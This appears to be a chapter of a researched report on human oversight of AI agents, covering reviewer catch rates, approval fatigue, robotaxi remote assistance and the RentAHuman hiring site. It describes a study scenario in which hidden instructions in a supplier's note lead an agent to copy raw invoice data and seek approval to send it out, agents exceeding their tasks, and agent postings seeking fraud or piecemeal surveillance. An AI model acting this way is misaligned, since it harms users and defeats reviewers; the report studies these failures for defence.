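People who search for something miss it more often when it is rarely there. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Lijo traces it to a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues. The effect matters because most experiments give reviewers far more mistakes to find than a good agent would make.

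*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day, in which 7 of its 18 actions exceeded its task. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and about a quarter of the ratings they saw were wrong. In Anthropic's test, each tester saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

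| What people checked | Share of cases that were wrong | Share of wrong cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's requests, with the evidence assembled | 50% | 76% |
| An agent's requests, with a plain prompt | 50% | 45% |
| An agent's everyday actions, one at a time | 39% | 60% |
| An AI's ratings of teaching videos | about 25% | 44% |
| A coding agent's commands | one per session | 14% |

These tasks differ in too many ways for the table to prove that reviewers catch a smaller share of mistakes when mistakes are rare. But it suggests that a company shouldn't expect its staff to catch 60% or 76% of mistakes when only one result in a hundred is wrong.

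False alarms may be part of the reason. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the wrong ratings but also objected to 10% of the correct ones. At those rates, a clerk who checks 10,000 invoices with 200 mistakes would flag 88 wrong invoices and 980 correct ones, so about one flag in twelve would be justified. With only 20 mistakes, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be. A clerk whose flags are nearly always wrong will learn to raise fewer of them, and she will then miss more real mistakes.

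Reviewers may also put in less effort when they trust the system. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which recruiters assessed job applicants with help from AI. Recruiters with the better AI read the résumés less carefully and made worse assessments than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

A better agent can therefore lower the catch rate. The next table shows how many mistakes remain after a clerk has checked all 10,000 invoices.

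| Agent's error rate | Catch rate of 80% | Catch rate of 50% | Catch rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 100 | 160 |
| 1% | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 25 | 40 |

If the agent's error rate halves from 2% to 1% but the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, the number of mistakes that get through rises from 40 to 50 per 10,000 items. In general, halving the error rate lets more mistakes through if the reviewer's miss rate more than doubles. A careful reviewer's miss rate can double more easily because it starts low. If a reviewer already misses 60% of mistakes, that rate can't double, so halving the agent's error rate always reduces the number that get through.

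### When a person improves the result

A reviewer can also do harm by overruling correct answers, so a high catch rate isn't enough. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer.

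People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores vary). But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

People working with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when people were the better of the two, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One research team found both patterns with the same experimental design. In classifying bird pictures, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant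 difference.

The kind of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone (by 0.27) when people had to choose among fixed options. They did slightly better (by 0.19) when people had to create something, such as a text or picture, but this gain could be due to chance.

In a follow-up by the same group, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), people with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 across 1,955 results. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35, a somewhat larger loss than in 2024. The two estimates are too imprecise to show that the loss has grown, but it has clearly not gone away with newer AI. The loss can be large. In a 2024 experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, physicians scored 74% for diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone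 scored 92%.

One exception is *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), in which people decided how much stock to order with advice from a language model and a conventional planning algorithm. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives: people using only the algorithm, and the model using the algorithm without a person.

The wholesaler's clerk probably makes the best use of her time on cases where she knows something the agent doesn't, such as when a dispatcher has told her that eight drills left that morning. She is likely to add little by rereading printed figures that the agent reads more accurately than she does.

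### Whether people lose their skills

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Margondai and colleagues review, experienced doctors began using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When working without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before they started using it and 22.4% afterwards.

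The study followed only 19 doctors and didn't randomly assign anyone to use AI. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, and the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. The drop justifies a better study but is weak evidence by itself that AI makes doctors worse.

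Research on pilots is older and more settled. Pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual flying skills, but they get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Bainbridge had expected plant operators to lose their manual skills. The mental skills that decline in pilots are closer to what a reviewer of AI work needs.

Research on earlier tools also gives some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But students with calculators still decide what to calculate, while an agent may take over the whole problem, so the comparison is limited.

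### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. An agent produces plans, tool calls and output faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. For example, they trust the agent's plan to show what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passed its tests. As they get less practice at the work, they become worse at judging it and rely on the agent even more.

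They add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals will teach models to write that way, which makes careful review even harder.

The experiments on automation bias and approval fatigue support the first part of this argument. There is much less evidence for the claim about lasting damage to people's abilities. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but Margondai and colleagues consider it suggestive at most, because it had 54 participants and a published comment has reported problems with its analysis. The training loop is a plausible prediction, but nobody has yet shown it happening in a deployed agent.

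Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions while the user tries to follow along, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. To the objection that better tools will solve the problem, they reply that tools help, but they doubt that an explanation is much use to a tired reviewer who no longer knows the work. Anthropic's test strengthens this second objection, because the automated check didn't need an alert person and its catch rate stayed the same throughout the session.

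### Fewer requests

If people stop reading approval requests because there are too many, sending fewer should help. Yan tested this with 113 participants. One group approved or refused all 18 of the agent's actions. A second group had an AI that let 8 harmless actions through and asked about the other 10. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

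The first group blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the task, and the second blocked 54%. The group that set its own rules saw only 10.9 requests on average but blocked just 40%. Few of its failures came from careless "allow" rules. Its participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope requests they saw, compared with 40% in the first group. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, since they rated their control about as highly as the other groups did.

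The session lasted only about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue to build up, so any benefit from seeing fewer requests had little chance to appear. The comparison also wasn't fully random, because later recruits all went into the group with rules. Even so, a company can't assume that people who see half as many requests will read each one twice as carefully. Anthropic's automated check also reduces the number of requests, but it did better in Anthropic's test because the software caught more dangerous commands.

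### Planted errors

A company can estimate a clerk's catch rate by planting errors in her work. The mistakes she reports aren't enough, because nobody knows how many she missed. If the wholesaler adds 50 altered invoices and she finds 40, her catch rate on them is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Somebody has to remove the altered invoices before the agent pays them. Lijo warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is, perhaps because invented mistakes are more obvious than real ones.

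Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare. If the agent gets 10 of 10,000 invoices wrong, 50 planted errors make mistakes six times as common. Bainbridge considered a version of this idea and rejected it, because operators who see a computer fail more often will stop trusting it. The wholesaler could reduce that risk by telling its clerks that it plants errors and later showing them which ones.

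Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a planted error should get a break, a different task or retraining. They also point out that managers could use the same records to judge or discipline staff. A clerk who fears this might flag everything, giving the wholesaler a high catch rate but many false alarms.

### Independent information

Reviewers do better when they get evidence that doesn't come from the agent. In one scenario from Hossain and colleagues, the user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's instruction.

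With a plain prompt, volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests. When the prompt showed the exact action, they approved 43%. When it also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of what the agent had done, they approved 32.5%. They approved 24% when the prompt contained the same facts but stated the consequence in a sentence (for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows) and linked to the evidence. A separate program recorded the agent's actions, so the evidence did not depend on the agent's account.

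Most of the gain came from the added facts, and the difference between the last two versions could be chance. The evidence also raised the median decision time from 16 seconds with the plain prompt to 33 seconds with the final version, and lowered the share of legitimate requests that volunteers approved from 92% to 86%.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of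 the traffic light, but only the traffic light could show which cases needed a closer look.

### Practice without AI

Bainbridge recommended letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. She added that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who oversee agents regularly work unaided, and rotate between tasks with and without AI.

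The clerk could process a few dozen invoices a month herself before seeing the agent's version. The evidence that AI users lose skills is weak, so this may not help her keep hers, but it takes little extra work. It would also give the wholesaler a small independent check on the agent and train new clerks who have never matched an invoice by hand.

### What attentive reviewers stop

Reviewers often do better when more is at stake. When Yan's participants decided on every action, 27 of 34 refused to let the agent announce publicly that they were travelling, but only 4 refused to let it phone the airport, an unrequested call that would have done little harm. The group still allowed 94% of the necessary actions. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of the largest planted errors and 29% of the smallest.

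A catch rate that counts every mistake equally can understate a reviewer's value. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes that cost $50 each and 10 that cost $5,000 each, and a clerk catches 29% of the small ones and 55% of the large ones. She catches about 31% of the mistakes but prevents about 53% of the losses.

People also read more carefully when they have a real decision to make, which may be why Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. Plans come up less often than commands and describe what the agent is about to do in terms users can judge. Although Anthropic's automated check did far better than its testers, the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

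The Michigan unemployment agency's fraud accusations were wrong less than half as often when a human reviewer was involved. The reviewers may have had different cases, and they still got many wrong, but their involvement probably spared some people from losing wages they were owed. But high stakes don't help reviewers catch mistakes if they don't read the request, as with the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

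## Remote help for driverless cars and robots

A driverless car that needs remote help may be stopped in a traffic lane with an ambulance behind it, so somebody has to be free to answer within seconds. Much of what the public knows about this help comes from letters that seven companies sent in early 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating it. Aurora runs driverless trucks, and the other six (May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) work mainly on cars that carry passengers.

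### From request to answer

A driverless vehicle requests remote help when its software can't confidently interpret a situation. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of an unusual road closure. Motional's cars may request help with odd traffic controls where they pick up passengers. Waymo's cars also send requests as an extra check when they could confidently continue, and for simple matters such as whether the car is clean.

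The mix of requests changes as the software improves. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, because its cars have gotten better at changing lanes and driving around obstacles. These are shares of all requests, so they don't show whether the total fell.

The system sends the request to a free worker. Waymo's workers wait in a common pool and receive only the kinds of request they are certified to handle. Zoox's workers can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see the car's planned actions. Motional's workers can see the views from the outside cameras and the car's proposed plan, but cannot see or hear inside the cabin.

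The simplest request is a yes-or-no question. For other requests, the worker approves the car's plan or suggests a different path, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. She may also tell the car to stop somewhere while she works out what is going on.

The car checks a suggested path against its own sensors before following it. In one of Waymo's examples, a worker suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride into its path. May Mobility's software can also adjust or refuse a suggestion.

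If nobody answers, the car may work out what to do by itself. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars do this for the vast majority of requests before a worker has replied. Otherwise the vehicle is supposed to reach a safe position and stop, which for an Aurora truck could mean pulling off the freeway. Motional may send someone to a car that remote staff can't get moving. When Zoox's workers are too busy, the company can bring in more, pass sessions to another centre or take robotaxis out of service.

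### Advice and remote driving

In all these exchanges, the software still steers and brakes. In remote driving, a person does this from a distance, using video that is always slightly delayed. Remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds, according to research cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation. A car going 30 miles an hour travels 13 feet in that time. The same delay hardly matters when the car is stopped and the person only has to answer yes or no.

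| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Advise | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Advise | Nevada | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Advise | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, or drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Advise, or prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
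| Zoox | Advise | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff take over the driving. It calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive. The car is stationary when staff take control, and the software limits its speed. At 10 miles an hour, a car travels about four feet during a 300-millisecond delay, so delay matters more for Tesla's remote driving than for anything the other companies described, but Tesla gave Markey no figure for it.

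Waymo has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road, next to the shoulder. It lets a specially trained worker in the US prompt the car to creep forward a short distance with its wheels at a fixed angle. Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

### How many cars one worker can help

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026. The company had 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each worker on duty. Together, the cars gave over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week.

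Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of 400,000 rides. The time they spend helping cars must be shorter, because this figure includes time spent waiting for requests and the work of a senior team that deals with crashes, the police and towing. Waymo hasn't published the actual handling time per ride.

If Waymo's cars average 20 miles an hour, remote workers could be involved for at most 6% of driving time, which rules out the idea that people secretly drive the cars most of the time. The fleet covers about ten miles per ride, including empty trips between passengers, and that takes 30 minutes at that speed.

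KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators. Keeping 70 on duty around the clock would take 11,760 hours of work a week, or 294 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. With 294 people, Waymo would have about ten cars for each remote worker it pays, directly or through a contractor.

The fleet has since grown. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, relays Bloomberg figures that add up to at least 3,800 cars in September 2026. If 70 workers were still on duty, there would be 54 cars per worker. Waymo would need about 89 workers on duty to keep the old ratio. Herger roughly estimates four million rides a month, assuming that cars elsewhere are about as busy as those in the San Francisco Bay Area. If that is right, 70 workers would have at most about 46 seconds per ride.

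How far a company can raise the ratio depends on how often cars need help and how long it takes. Suppose a car drives for *t* minutes between requests and each request takes a worker *h* minutes. While one car drives, the worker can deal with *t*/*h* others, so the most she can look after is

*N* = *t*/*h* + 1.

Fan-out is the number of cars one worker can look after. If each car asks for help after an hour of driving and each request takes a minute, one worker can look after 61 cars. If better software lets each car drive for two hours before asking, the worker can look after 121. Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per worker would keep workers constantly busy if each request took 30 seconds and each car asked after 21 minutes of driving. Waymo's workers presumably spend some time waiting, which would mean that the cars ask less often than that or that each request takes less time.

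### Why some workers have to be idle

The formula assumes that each request arrives exactly when the worker is free, but real requests bunch together. If they arrive at random and take a minute on average, but vary in length, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait for a single worker as *u*/(1 − *u*) minutes, where *u* is the share of her time that she is busy. The average wait is one minute if she is busy half the time, and nine minutes if she is busy 90% of the time, which is too long for a car in the middle of a junction.

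Remote workers need much less idle time when they share one queue of requests. With 70 workers who are each busy 90% of the time, the average wait is only about 2.5 seconds, because they are unlikely to all be busy for long. This is a good reason for Waymo to send each request to whichever qualified worker is free, instead of assigning 43 cars to each. Sharing a queue also favours large fleets, since a company with three workers on duty needs a larger share of them idle to keep waits as short.

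But this calculation assumes that cars request help independently of one another. If something makes hundreds of cars ask at once, everyone in the pool will be busy.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, but sometimes request confirmation from a worker before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

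The fan-out formula shows how quickly this can happen. These figures are invented, because Waymo has published neither the number of requests nor how long they took. Suppose 1,000 cars are in the affected area, each asks for help after five minutes of driving instead of an hour, and each answer takes a minute. One worker can then look after six cars instead of 61. Even if all 70 workers dealt only with San Francisco, they could look after 420 cars, and the other 580 would be waiting at any moment. Each car would wait about eight minutes for a worker after every five minutes of driving.

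Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Waymo's cars made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, and that people had to move more than 60 cars by hand. So about 96% of the stops ended without anyone going to the car. Many cars must have stopped more than once, because Bloomberg's figures put the Bay Area fleet at just over 1,200 cars even nine months later. The figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in some accounts is therefore probably a misreading.

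According to SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, a California law has required such hotlines to connect callers to a person within 30 seconds.

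Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, notes that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so workers might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard to do when each request goes separately to whichever worker is available. A stop that is safe for one car can trap another, which may then need help too.

Waymo suspended its service that evening and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. It has since changed the software so that it can notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, and the cars then don't have to request a check from a worker at dark signals. In the invented example, this would help more than extra staff, since keeping all 1,000 cars moving would otherwise take 167 workers. Whether removing the human check makes the junctions more dangerous depends on how often workers used to say no, which Waymo hasn't published either. But keeping the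 check can also be dangerous, because although it takes a few seconds on a normal day, it can hold up an ambulance during an outage.

The update solves the problem of dark signals, but an earthquake or a flood could confuse the cars in other ways. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the autonomous-vehicle expert Philip Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it could bring in more remote staff when demand rose, but it couldn't say how many people it had added for such surges. It also declined to tell the city the ratio of remote workers to cars. Anyone could work out an average from figures it had published two weeks earlier, but those figures don't show how many people were on duty on the night of the power cut.

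Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco again on July 4, 2026, in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). More remote workers would probably have made little difference to cars that had empty batteries and were blocked by traffic.

### What the companies kept secret

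Markey asked each of the seven companies 14 questions, including how often remote workers help and how often their answers change what the vehicle does. Every company refused to give the frequency. Waymo and May Mobility also withheld their internal rules and the details of any crashes or near-misses that remote help had contributed to, calling both confidential business information. Tesla didn't answer the questions about either. Motional said it had had no such crash or near-miss.

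Markey argues that cars that often need human guidance are less autonomous than their makers claim, and that the public should be able to judge this. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since most requests resolve themselves, and that requests per mile have fallen. May Mobility said that companies count remote help sessions differently, so comparing their numbers could be misleading.

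Both objections are reasons to publish better figures. A company could report how many requests its workers answered per thousand miles, how many of those answers changed the car's plan, and how long the slowest 1% took. The slowest answers would show whether it had enough spare staff, which an average of "a matter of seconds" doesn't show. Waymo also objects that competitors could learn from the data how its engineering is progressing. That may well be true, but waiting times would reveal less than a list of the situations its software has trouble with.

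Waymo was also the only company with remote staff overseas. About half of its workers are in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's report calls this a safety risk because road rules differ, and also warns about foreign data-protection laws. Waymo says it trains these workers in the road rules of the places they serve, tests their English, and leaves crashes and other complex events to staff in the US. Motional exempted a few workers from its own licence requirement because their disabilities prevented them from getting a licence.

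Markey's complaint about delay is weaker. Messages take 250 milliseconds to reach Waymo's overseas centres, compared with 150 for those in the US. Markey considers this gap dangerous because a situation on the road can change in tenths of a second. But a worker needs seconds to look at the scene and answer, so an extra tenth of a second each way adds little, and Waymo's cars are supposed to avoid collisions without the worker's help. Markey acknowledges in his report that no research or federal standard establishes how much delay is too much for advice.

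Working conditions vary more than the delays do. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Training takes about 60 days at Motional, and Waymo makes its workers requalify every six months. Bainbridge pointed out that people get worse at watching a quiet screen after about half an hour, but most of these workers respond to requests instead of watching continuously. Nobody has published how their accuracy changes over a shift.

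Markey has asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and plans to propose binding rules, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Politicians from both parties have raised concerns about overseas staff. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, separately requested an inquiry into Waymo's workers in the Philippines.

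### A wrong answer about a school bus

All seven companies told Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of January 12, 2026, casts doubt on this. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, but passing the bus was illegal under Texas law.

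This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary finding by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. In his report, Markey asks whether the worker had an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The worker was in Novi, Michigan, so the case is not evidence against the overseas staff. A slow connection is an unlikely explanation, because the car had already stopped for the bus and drove off while the bus's arms were still out.

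The car's safety check probably couldn't have caught this mistake. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensor data and reject one that would hit a cyclist. But this car requested help because it couldn't reliably interpret the scene with the bus, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The road past the bus may also have been clear, in which case a collision check would have found nothing wrong.

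The car had been right to stop, and the person made the result worse by overruling it, which sometimes happens when people oversee AI. A more cautious design could require two workers to agree before a car drives past a possible school bus, or keep the car waiting until the bus leaves. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped. Other Waymo cars have passed school buses in Austin, and the company had recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of these incidents.

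Remote workers can also help after something has gone wrong. In another case the NTSB is investigating, a Waymo car hit a student who was on foot in Santa Monica, California. A worker in Novi called emergency services, then directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until police came. The student had minor injuries.

### Robots that people operate

A driverless car usually needs a person's help for a few seconds at a time, but some robots need it for much longer because a person has to operate them for the parts of a job that the software can't do. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for its home humanoid NEO in October 2025, it offered to have its staff operate the robot remotely for chores NEO hadn't learned.

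The fan-out formula also applies here. If a robot needs a person for a share *s* of its working time, the formula becomes *N* = 1/*s*. A delivery robot might drive itself along the pavement for nine minutes, then need a person to steer it across a road for one minute. It needs her a tenth of the time, so she can run at most ten robots, and fewer if customers won't accept a robot that waits at the kerb.

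If a person controls a humanoid's arms throughout a chore, one operator can run only one robot. The robot then saves no labour, and if it folds shirts at half the speed of a person, each shirt takes twice as much human time as folding it by hand. This can still be worth paying for if the operator works where wages are lower, if the place is dangerous, or if the recordings help the robot learn. Motional similarly uses the paths its workers approve as training data. One operator could run two humanoids that had learned to work alone half the time, or ten that had learned to work alone 90% of the time.

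Warehouse robots can also all need help at once. If a supplier changes its packaging overnight and the robots can't grip the new boxes, every robot handling them will call for an operator in the same hour. Unlike a car at a junction, a robot in an aisle can usually wait without blocking an ambulance, so the warehouse can accept some delay and keep fewer spare operators.

The operator of a home robot has to see the room to fold laundry, so the owner is letting a stranger look around the house. Motional avoids this privacy problem by showing its workers only the outside of the car.

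## Tasks that need a body or local knowledge

Remote operators can help only where they already have a machine to guide. The wholesaler's invoice agent has no machine in the warehouse, so a person has to go and count the disputed pallets of tiles.

Besides needing someone to move or inspect things, an agent may need a person to appear in person, for example to sign a lease, attend a meeting or show a passport at a bank. It may also need a fact that nobody has written down, such as the dispatcher's news about the replacement drills. It helps to distinguish these needs because they have different solutions. A camera can count pallets, but it can't satisfy a bank that insists on meeting its customer. Even with a robot to unload the tiles, the agent would still need someone to tell it that the dispatcher had changed the route.

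### Hiring a person through RentAHuman

RentAHuman is a website, launched in February 2026, where AI agents can hire people. Becher (2026) describes how it works in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. A developer connects an agent to the site through the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for giving agents access to outside services) or an ordinary programming interface. The agent can then search people's profiles by location and hourly rate and message someone. If no candidate stands out, it can publish a posting with instructions and a price, and choose among the people who apply.

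The site holds the payment in escrow, so neither side can spend the money while the job is under way. The worker does the job and uploads proof, usually a photo marked with the time or place. The agent compares the proof with its instructions and releases the money, and the site takes a cut.

The wholesaler's agent could offer $25 for a count of the pallets, with photos from two sides. It would have to check the person's work from those photos, and models often misread pictures. A photo from the front might not show that two pallets are missing at the back. The worker also gets paid as soon as the photos look right, so they have less reason to be careful than a clerk who will hear about a wrong count next week. A second worker could count the pallets independently, but that would double the cost.

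### What the postings asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 postings that were public on RentAHuman on February 20, 2026. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through automated channels and 204 through the website. A person can also use an automated channel, so this doesn't prove that AI agents wrote the 99 postings, but some of them do look automatic. One account published 20 postings, typically 28 seconds apart, and another told workers to send their results to an address that only a program on the sender's own computer could use. A program can also operate the website through a browser, so the true automated share could be higher than a third.

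Workers can't easily tell who is hiring them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including all 99 that had used an automated channel.

Workers could do 91.7% of the jobs from anywhere. That leaves about 25 that required someone to be in a particular place, though elsewhere the researchers count only 14 such jobs. One of these was to deliver a cold soft drink to a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30.

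The researchers sorted the abusive postings into six classes. Some posters wanted workers to open accounts in bulk, impersonate someone at work, help get past a login check, or join financial services for the referral bonus. Others wanted to buy social media followers or gather information about a place or person. The six classes contain 35 postings, or 12% of the total, though the researchers count 51 abusive postings when they test ways to screen them out. In at least 18 of the 35, the poster was paying mainly for the use of a real person's identity. Banks and websites ask customers to prove they are real people because software can't easily supply that proof, so fraudsters will pay people for it.

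The largest class, with 12 postings, is information gathering. Seven of the 12 came from one automated system that asked workers to phone an organisation, such as a public library, and confirm details like its opening hours. A company that keeps a business directory might want these details, but the researchers worry that someone could use the same method to find out when a particular person is in a building. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer's commentary in JURIST, describes how an agent could divide the surveillance of one person into small errands for several workers, none of whom would know what the others had seen.

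Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 postings, and only one was harmless. The researchers wrote the rules after reading and classifying the same postings, so they would probably be less accurate on new ones. Still, some people asked so openly for fraudulent accounts that a keyword search would have found their postings.

### Sign-ups and paid work

RentAHuman attracted workers much faster than jobs. It reported 539,000 registered workers within three weeks of its launch. By March it had more than 590,000 workers and 11,300 open postings. JURIST put the platform's July figure at 776,000, and in early December RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries. Most people joined in the first weeks, and the total grew by only about 11,000 between July and December.

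The site's home page doesn't show how many jobs people have completed. The latest figure comes from co-founder Patricia Tani, who told Becher in March that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. That would be fewer than one job for every hundred people who had signed up.

Other evidence suggests even less paid work. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools, summarises an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. It says a researcher downloaded the site's data in February and found that more than 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates and that every profile showed zero bookings. This may be consistent with Tani's figure, which is a few weeks more recent. The site also handles direct bookings separately from public postings, so a worker hired through a posting might still show no bookings.

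Mehta and Deshkumar found 37 postings marked as completed, but 35 showed no worker in any of the available places. One of the researchers tested a posting by following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application or paid. The researchers suspect that posters often get what they want from applicants and then close the job. One test can't show how common this is, and some posters may have closed jobs they no longer needed.

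The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days trying to earn money on the site and earned nothing. Wilkins, in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, reports that Rogers got no offers at $20 an hour or at $5. Rogers then applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, and heard nothing back. An agent accepted him for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic, but he ignored its follow-up because the delivery was a publicity stunt for an AI start-up. The agent sent him ten messages, sometimes every 30 minutes, and then emailed him at work. Finally, he took a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he took a taxi to the pick-up point, learned on the way that it had moved, and arrived to find that the flyers weren't ready.

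Rogers could perhaps have earned $110 by delivering the flowers, so his experience doesn't show that nobody gets paid. But every job he found involved advertising an AI company. Futurism similarly describes holding up signs in public as the site's usual job. An advertiser who pays someone to hold a sign saying that an AI hired them is paying for publicity, so such jobs are weak evidence of how much physical help agents need.

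The company's early income may also have come largely from workers. In *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, the founder reports $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. Employers pay no subscription, but workers can pay $9.99 a month for a verified account, so about 2,000 paying workers would account for the whole sum.

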